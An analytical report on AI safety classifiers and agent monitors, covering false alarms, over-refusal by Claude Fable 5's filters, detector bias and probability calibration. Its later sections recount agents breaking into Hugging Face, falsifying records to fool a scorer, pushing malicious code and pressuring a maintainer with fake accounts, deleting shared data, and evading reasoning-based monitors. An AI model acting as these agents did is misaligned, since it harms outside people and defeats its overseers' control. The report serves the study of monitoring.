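*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules, which the company calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid helping anyone acquire, purify or produce restricted chemicals. A model that hasn't had the usual training to refuse requests writes examples in every category, including requests and both harmful and harmless replies. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some of them as an attacker might, and add harmless text from contractors. They then fine-tune a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting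 mistaken refusals.

The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may be a word or a topic instead of a purpose. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, and "kill" appears in 90 of the harmful ones but only 10 of the harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds of harm by

(90/1,000) / (10/1,000) = 9

A simple classifier that treats each word separately would apply that factor to a programmer who wants to kill a process (stop a running program). If the developer replaced 80 of the other harmless examples with ones about killing processes, weeds or time, the factor would fall to 1, and the classifier would have to use the rest of the sentence. Language models use context, but they can learn similar shortcuts.

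Matched pairs show how much a classifier has to understand.

| Harmless request | Harmful request | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a process that has frozen? | How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught? | A word |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | Which cleaning products should I mix to poison somebody? | A topic |
| Find the security holes in this program (from its owner) | Find the security holes in this program (from a thief) | Every word |

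Better training examples can help with the first two pairs but not the third, because its two requests have identical text. For that pair, a developer has to allow both requests, block both, or find out more about who is asking.

OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying content against a policy that the operator supplies. An operator could therefore exempt a harmless use by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier.

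### Tests with alarming words

Researchers have tested chatbots for mistaken refusals since at least 2023, when Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published *XSTest*. It contains 250 harmless prompts, including one about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts when it ran with Meta's original safety instructions. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to the model overreacting to particular words. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, as we would expect if the models had different thresholds for refusing.

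Both tests measure refusals by the chatbot itself, but separate detectors make similar mistakes. An attacker's hidden instruction often tells a model to "ignore" something, but a harmless user might also ask it to ignore spelling mistakes. *InjecGuard* (2024) tested prompt-injection detectors on 339 harmless inputs containing such trigger words, and the accuracy of leading detectors fell close to that of random guessing. The paper also improved its own detector by finding words that set it off and training it on harmless sentences containing them.

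Tests like these deliberately use difficult prompts, so they overstate how often ordinary users are refused. By 2025, developers were also reporting refusals on real traffic.

### Constitutional classifiers on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of classifiers that guard against chemical weapons. The share of queries refused on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), up from 14%. An earlier prototype, built mainly to withstand attackers, had refused many more queries.

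Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran an improved system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

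Even if every refusal were a mistake, the false alarm rate could not be much above 0.05%, because nearly all queries are presumably harmless. This upper limit is far below the rates in most tests of language-model monitors, but it doesn't determine precision, the share of refused queries that were real threats. A million queries would produce 500 refusals, and precision would be 2% if 10 of the refused queries were real threats and 80% if 400 were.

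Anthropic also describes the new figure as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues made a closer comparison by running their own version of the older design. It refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop from that version is about a third.

| System | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 1.9 | 100 |
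| Reads request and reply together | 0.038% | 0.9 | 150 |
| Reads them together, in two stages | 0.036% | 0.9 | 28 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The final system refused fewer queries than the older design and also let fewer attacks through, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve. But the evidence that it let fewer attacks through is weaker than the table makes it look, because the testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious vulnerabilities in the four systems, and their questions and payments changed between rounds.

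Part of the improvement probably comes from context. A reply about "food flavourings" looks innocent until the classifier also reads the request, which used the phrase as code for chemical ingredients. Context should also help clear harmless replies that look suspicious on their own.

The final system also checks flagged exchanges again before refusing. A probe that needs little computing power reads the chatbot's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. Only about one in 110 of those ends in a refusal. The probe can be very sensitive because most of its false alarms use only a little extra computing time and the user never notices them.

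The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), so a single alarming word could trigger it. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the average score of 16 consecutive tokens. A score of z corresponds to a probability of harm of 1/(1 + e^−z). If "kill" scores 6 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each, the word alone would imply a probability of 99.8%, but the average of −1.5 implies 18%.

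Averaging helps less when a whole conversation is about a sensitive topic. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even with the same overall refusal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

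That figure includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to divert, so it is not a false alarm rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions with 20 requests would contain a flag. An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers diverted them all, the total could still be under 5%, even though biologists could never use the new model for their work.

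Claude Fable 5's safety filters restricted some harmless requests, which is close to treating harmless users as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, although it soon received a normal answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says the filters seem "quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, but considers them consistent with Anthropic's position. Neither article measured how often harmless requests triggered the filters.

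If the rule was to divert nearly all biology questions, the classifier applied it correctly when it flagged "What is protein?", just as an intrusion detector can correctly match its rule to innocent activity. Telling the user that the topic is restricted would then be accurate, but telling them that they had attempted something dangerous would inflate the threat.

Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5's answers worse for users who seemed to be developing advanced language models. After an outcry, it switched to a downgrade that users can see. This makes false alarms easier to measure, because users can report a downgrade they think was a mistake.

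The cybersecurity classifiers became stricter within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the researchers' work routine and defensive. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its account is right, one well-publicised miss led to a classifier that raises many more false alarms without preventing much harm.

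Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, and retraining it on new examples. In August the company reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users should now get answers about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

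If one in 100 of the original fallbacks had concerned dangerous work, and the new classifier still caught it, precision would have risen from 1% to about 7%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but gave no miss rate. It also said that the new classifier distinguishes requests better and that the boundary now lets more of them through. Without the miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in fallbacks.

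Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, still sends many cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and many biology queries to Opus 5. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards. Checking who the applicants are provides evidence that is often missing from the text of a request, such as whether someone looking for security holes is paid to fix them.

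### The developers' case

Anthropic's main argument is that missing a dangerous user could be catastrophic. According to its assessments, Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous work can also look like ordinary research, and an attacker can imitate a legitimate project. For example, scientists grow pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

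Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so the miss rate for a single attempt can be misleadingly low. In Anthropic's tests, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts got past the first constitutional classifiers. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 20 would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. To make such successes less useful, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier may then expose only low-risk material.

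The fallback to a less capable model makes false alarms less harmful, because users still receive a competent answer. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A broad classifier let most people use it in the meantime.

The fallback to a weaker model hurts some users more than others. Someone with one question about a symptom loses little, but a biologist whose questions all go to the weaker model has no reason to pay for the stronger one. The fallback also prevents harm only if the weaker model would help an attacker less. According to Anthropic, this was not the case for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The case for a wide margin is therefore strong only where the new model offers dangerous help that weaker models can't.

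A developer who deliberately sets a low threshold as a safety margin, and describes it accurately, is not inflating the threat. How low the threshold should be depends on the classifier's calibration and on the harm done by false alarms and missed threats.

### Fewer flags without more misses

A wide margin makes up for a classifier's difficulty in telling similar cases apart, and a better classifier may reduce the need for one. OpenAI trained a new detector of child sexual abuse images with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit. OpenAI estimates that the detector would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

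Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520, including about 100 that showed abuse.

| | Old tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images found | 100 | 100 |
| False flags | 900 | 420 |
| Precision | 10% | 19% |

The near-doubling of precision matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. In this example, false flags fall by 53%, more than the 48% fall in all flags, because all the correct flags remain. If half the old tool's flags had been correct, the same reduction would have removed nearly all the false ones. Raising the old tool's threshold could also have removed many false flags, but the tool would normally have missed more abuse.

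These figures are the developer's own estimate, and results from early users are harder to interpret. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The lower rate at invideo AI does not show that the classifier was less accurate there, because that rate counts bans, while fal's covers only high-confidence flags.

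False flags can do more harm here than in a chatbot with a fallback, because a reviewer may have to view a user's private photograph and an innocent user may lose an account. But a missed image can leave a child in danger, so fewer false flags would be little improvement if detection also fell.

### Who bears the errors

The same classifier detects abuse much less often in images of some children than in images of others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) cites results that OpenAI published by race. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often.

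The test images may not represent what people upload, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Still, if the test is realistic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish comparable results, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

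Text moderation classifiers have wrongly flagged Black users more often than other users. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The problem came partly from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

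More examples with the same biased labels would not correct this error. A test based on those labels would not reveal it either, because it would count the false positives as correct. The developers would first have to have people who understand the dialect relabel the examples.

Rodriguez and colleagues cite that study as part of years of research on demographic disparities, and they expect similar gaps in other child-safety classifiers. A lower threshold might catch more of the images that OpenAI's classifier misses, but it would also produce more false flags. Training the classifier on better images of the children it serves worst could reduce misses without increasing false flags.

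Biologists and security researchers have been the most likely to lose access to Claude Fable 5's full abilities, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect. Anthropic's verification programmes may help established teams more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. The published averages for Fable 5 and the constitutional classifiers combine all users, so they don't show how often people in any of these groups are wrongly flagged.

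## How often does a flag reflect hostile intent?

Nobody has measured how often flags on AI agents reflect hostile intent. A monitor cannot always infer intent from an agent's actions, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions can run the same command as one that set out to do damage. Safety classifiers have a similar problem, since a student and a poisoner may ask the same question. In the cases that developers and investigators have published, agents rarely seem to have sought harm for its own sake. But in the worst incidents of 2026, agents broke rules to complete their assigned tasks, and some wrote beforehand that what they were about to do broke the rules.

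### Four claims in one flag

A flag on an agent's action can imply that the act occurred, that nobody authorised it, that it did harm, and that the agent meant to harm or deceive somebody. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. One of those branches could have held the only copy of a colleague's work.

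| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The act occurred | The command is in the log and the branches are gone | Established |
| Nobody authorised it | The user meant only the copies on their own computer | Established |
| It did harm | The colleague lost a week's work | Established |
| The agent meant to harm or deceive | None of the above | Open |

Even authorisation can be hard to judge. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed change to some code has not authorised it to overwrite the code's history.

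Investigators can assess an AI agent's intent without assuming it has conscious wishes, by asking which goal best predicts what it does when circumstances change. An agent that deleted the branches because it thought they belonged to the user would likely stop once it learned that other people use them, while one that was trying to destroy the colleague's work would likely look for another way to do so.

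### Four causes of a dangerous action

Any of Anthropic's four causes of dangerous agent actions could explain the deleted branches, but the agent would behave differently under each if investigators changed something and reran it.

| Cause | What happened | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|---|
| Excess zeal | The agent knew the branches were shared and deleted them to be helpful | It stops if the user forbids the deletion |
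| Honest mistake | The agent took the shared branches for the user's own | It stops if it learns that they are shared |
| Injected instructions | A file that the agent read told it to delete them | It leaves them alone if the file is gone |
| Misaligned goal | The deletion served a goal of the agent's own | It pursues the same goal by other means and in other tasks |

If an attacker planted the instructions, the attacker had hostile intent but the agent did not. A monitor is then right to report "malicious activity" but wrong to report "malicious agent".

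When Anthropic introduced the classifier, it said that it did not see misaligned goals in practice, and it tuned the classifier to catch excess zeal and honest mistakes. Bayes' rule applies to motives as it does to threats, so if misaligned goals are that rare, suspicious behaviour can still be unlikely to reflect one. Suppose one in 1,000 unauthorised deletions results from a misaligned goal, and the monitor notices that an agent's closing summary doesn't mention the deletion, which looks like concealment. Suppose also that agents with misaligned goals would leave it out 90% of the time, and that other agents leave it out 10% of the time because their summaries are short. Among 1,000 deletions, about 100 would be omitted by agents without misaligned goals and an average of 0.9 by agents with them. The omission makes a misaligned goal about nine times as likely, but the probability is still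 only about 0.9%.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

In March 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. Many of those came from tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

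If the total was 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That rate doesn't measure the monitor's precision, which is the share of alerts that reviewers confirmed as misbehaviour. For example, if 600 of 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests and reviewers confirmed 100 of the other 400, precision in ordinary use would be 25%. Even a confirmed alert might involve an overeager agent rather than a hostile one.

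The counts are less informative about what the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, plus others. This check is useful, but employees can report only what they notice, so an agent that hid its conduct well could escape both them and the monitor.

Suppose ten of the sessions had involved real scheming. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching none would be about one in 1,000. If it had only a 5% chance, because schemers try to hide what they are doing, the chance of catching none would be about 60%. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore good evidence against frequent scheming that the monitor can recognise, but weak evidence against rare scheming that it can't.

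The number of security incidents found can depend on where investigators look. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts the scan had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

### The dispute over scheming

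Researchers use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of scheming have read too much intent into what models do. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers emphasised striking moments, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

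One of the best-known stories about AI deception has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and had pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Other studies lacked a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In an experiment on "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model simply following instructions would do the same. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves. However, Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of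 its games.

They also argue that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep working, and a reader may interpret this as an attempt to survive. A model that wavered between two desserts after conflicting instructions would be behaving the same way, but nobody would call it dangerous.

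All twelve critics worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and they said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

The *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models which cheated in its tests did so despite being aware that users would not want this. If so, the cheating was not an honest mistake. But the finding relies on the models' written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well such reasoning reflects what produces a model's answers.

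A second reply is that researchers who want to find a rare failure before it happens have to create artificial scenarios that might cause it. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, deliberately looking for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic also cites a real case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a programming library, and the agent published a personal attack to make the volunteer reconsider.

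That case also limits another argument by Summerfield and colleagues, who compare a model to an actor whose role as a gangster does not reveal a wish to hurt people. An agent with access to real accounts can hurt people while playing a part, so the comparison is more useful for explaining its conduct than for deciding whether to stop it.

In a later study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases.

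### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical but went ahead anyway, so an honest mistake cannot explain the incident.

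The agents' aim was narrower than the damage might suggest. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also hoped to find solutions, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

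The agents also falsified records of what they had done in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the falsifications METR noticed were obvious, small-scale trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying their records was always about the scorer, though a monitor could reasonably have reported this as an attempt to escape human oversight. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst such cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

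The agents therefore did mean to deceive, but there is little evidence that they meant to deceive their developers. This distinction matters for explaining the incident, but it is only slightly reassuring, because a falsified record misleads anyone who relies on it, regardless of whom the agent meant to deceive.

METR had six days at OpenAI and studied one week of activity. It could not run the main model involved, so it could not test whether the model would still attack if the evidence were changed. It also had to use AI models to read most of the transcripts. According to a footnote quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one of these AI reviewers did not make clear that the code submission it described was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had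 approved the submission. METR found no evidence that either reviewer had deliberately understated the deception.

Some participants in that discussion argued that the inquiry was too narrow and that OpenAI's power to redact the report meant it was not fully independent. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The clean result OpenAI published in March covered different work in an earlier period, so it could not have ruled this out.

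### The UK test

An honest mistake is more plausible in another incident from July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was taking a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with internet access and without its usual safeguards. It tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person outside the test, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

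Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. In August, the institute did not know how far the model believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested this with the kind of controlled comparison their colleagues had called for a year earlier.

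The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

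Mythos 5 held to its mistaken view that the maintainer was simulated even as the evidence against it grew, whereas an honest mistake should have disappeared. It also defended this view with poor arguments. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported this view, which would have made the attack acceptable if true. They call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task, but they say motives are difficult to analyse.

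The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments were always more likely to conclude that the maintainer wasn't. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model also makes bad arguments for stopping. But Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

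Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Of the two models that never did, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave the limits of the task or the potential harm as its reason, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. So neither a harmful act nor the absence of one establishes what a model intended. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, which may explain some of their restraint.

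GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is especially hard to classify. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) found that the model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. We would not expect an agent that wanted to hide an attack to ask permission. But the model also created fake identities to deceive programmers. It usually wrote that the results it saw were fabricated, so it may behave differently in a real setting.

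Anthropic's incidents suggest that similar acts can have different explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model attacked significantly less often when Anthropic reran it with signs that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns. Mythos 5 kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that recorded only the break-ins would have flagged all three in much the same way.

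Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning in these incidents, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Together with METR's findings, this suggests that the serious threats of 2026 came mainly from agents going too far in pursuing their tasks. The threats were still real, and one of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

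### When intent matters

The decision to block an action rarely depends on the agent's intent. Deleting shared work without permission is worth stopping whether the agent is confused, overeager, hijacked or hostile. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code therefore receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Adding those explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results left it without evidence of permission, and it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

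Reading an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor too lenient. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests. The model argued that everything was simulated, which would have led the monitors to rate the incident as posing no risk to anyone. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

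Motive becomes important afterwards, when people decide what to repair and how much else to distrust.

| Response | What has to be established |
|---|---|
| Block the action | It is dangerous and the user has not clearly allowed it |
| Restore data and tell those affected | It occurred and did harm |
| Clarify instructions or reduce the agent's access | The agent was overeager or mistaken |
| Find the planted text and warn other users | An attacker supplied the instructions |
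| Withdraw the model and recheck its earlier work | The agent may have deceived people or pursued a goal of its own |

Developers who mistake overeagerness for sabotage may withdraw a useful model when a clear limit on its permissions would have been enough. The opposite mistake may lead them to write clearer instructions and leave a hostile agent at work. Withdrawing a model requires much stronger evidence than blocking one command, but even a small chance of deception can justify rechecking safety-critical work. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, including how training produced those motives.

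Until someone has done that work, a flag can describe the act without naming a motive, as in "deleted shared branches without clear permission". Innocent explanations call for the same restraint. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

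## How can a monitor be calibrated for rare threats?

A report such as "deleted shared branches without clear permission" describes an act without guessing at a motive, but readers also need to know how likely the report is to be right. Most monitors produce a score that ranks cases by suspicion, not a probability. Developers can convert these scores into probabilities by comparing them with outcomes and then correcting for how rare threats are in real use.

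### Define the event and collect cases

A probability is useful only if somebody can later find out whether the event happened. Investigators can usually tell from the logs and the user's instructions whether an agent deleted or disclosed data without permission. That makes it a suitable event to predict, unlike whether the agent is hostile, which depends on a motive they may never establish.

Developers also have to decide whether to treat each action, session or whole task as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. If a monitor falsely flags 5% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten actions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and in 64% of those with 20. A developer who counts actions would therefore report a much lower false alarm rate than an operator who counts interrupted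 tasks.

The harmless cases should come from ordinary use, including infrequent events such as monthly backups and the security team's own tests. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents. Those actions are a good sample of work at Anthropic, but they may be a poor guide to the false alarm rate at a hospital or a school.

Threats are rare in ordinary use. In the million-action example, where 100 actions are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain no dangerous ones about nine times in ten. Developers therefore add past incidents and staged attacks to the data, often until half the examples are threats. A monitor fitted to this data will greatly overstate the danger in daily use unless the developers correct its scores.

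### Fit scores to probabilities

To calibrate a monitor, developers need labelled cases that they did not use to train it. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) explains that a model may separate its training examples perfectly, in which case scores fitted to those examples would all become 0% or 100%.

Platt scaling converts a score f into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

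p = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B))

A computer finds the values of A and B that make the observed outcomes most likely. Changing A makes the curve steeper or flatter, and changing B moves it along the scale. With A = −1 and B = 4, for example, a score of 2 becomes 12%, a score of 4 becomes 50% and a score of 6 becomes 88%. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), this curve follows from assuming that the scores of threats and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width. The d′ calculations earlier in the report use the same assumption.

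Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and averages the outcomes of neighbouring cases wherever they fall as the score rises.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted probability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The cases scored 3 and 4 are out of order, so both receive their average of 50%. The example also shows that isotonic regression can overfit a small dataset, since six cases cannot justify a probability of 0% or 100%.

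Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight problems, fitting each method on between 32 and 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did as well or better with more. But in every problem, at least 3% of the cases belonged to the class the models were trained to detect. When threats are much rarer, the number of threats in the sample is a better guide to which method to use than the sample's total size.

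Fitting can also make good probabilities worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug's *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) compared five methods on 21 classifiers. Platt scaling improved the probabilities in only about half the tests. Beta calibration, a related but more flexible method that can leave good scores unchanged, improved them in 67%. Venn–Abers improved them in 63% and had fewer severe failures. The tests used tabular data, not language models, but they are a reason to compare fitted and unfitted scores on fresh cases before choosing.

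### Correct for the base rate

Suppose developers fitted the scores on data in which a share b of cases were threats, and the share in real use is b′. A score is evidence because it is more common among threats than among harmless cases. Call the ratio between the two L. By Bayes' rule, the probability p on the fitting data satisfies

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × L

If L is the same in real use, the correct probability there, p′, satisfies

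p′/(1 − p′) = b′/(1 − b′) × L

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

In other words, developers multiply the odds by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. Elkan proved an equivalent formula.

If half the cases in the original data were threats, the prior odds were 1, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is a threat in real use, the prior odds fall to 1/9,999 and the corrected odds are 9/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. A monitor that still reported 90% would overstate the probability of a threat about a thousandfold.

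| Probability on half-threat data | Corrected, one threat in 100 | Corrected, one threat in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
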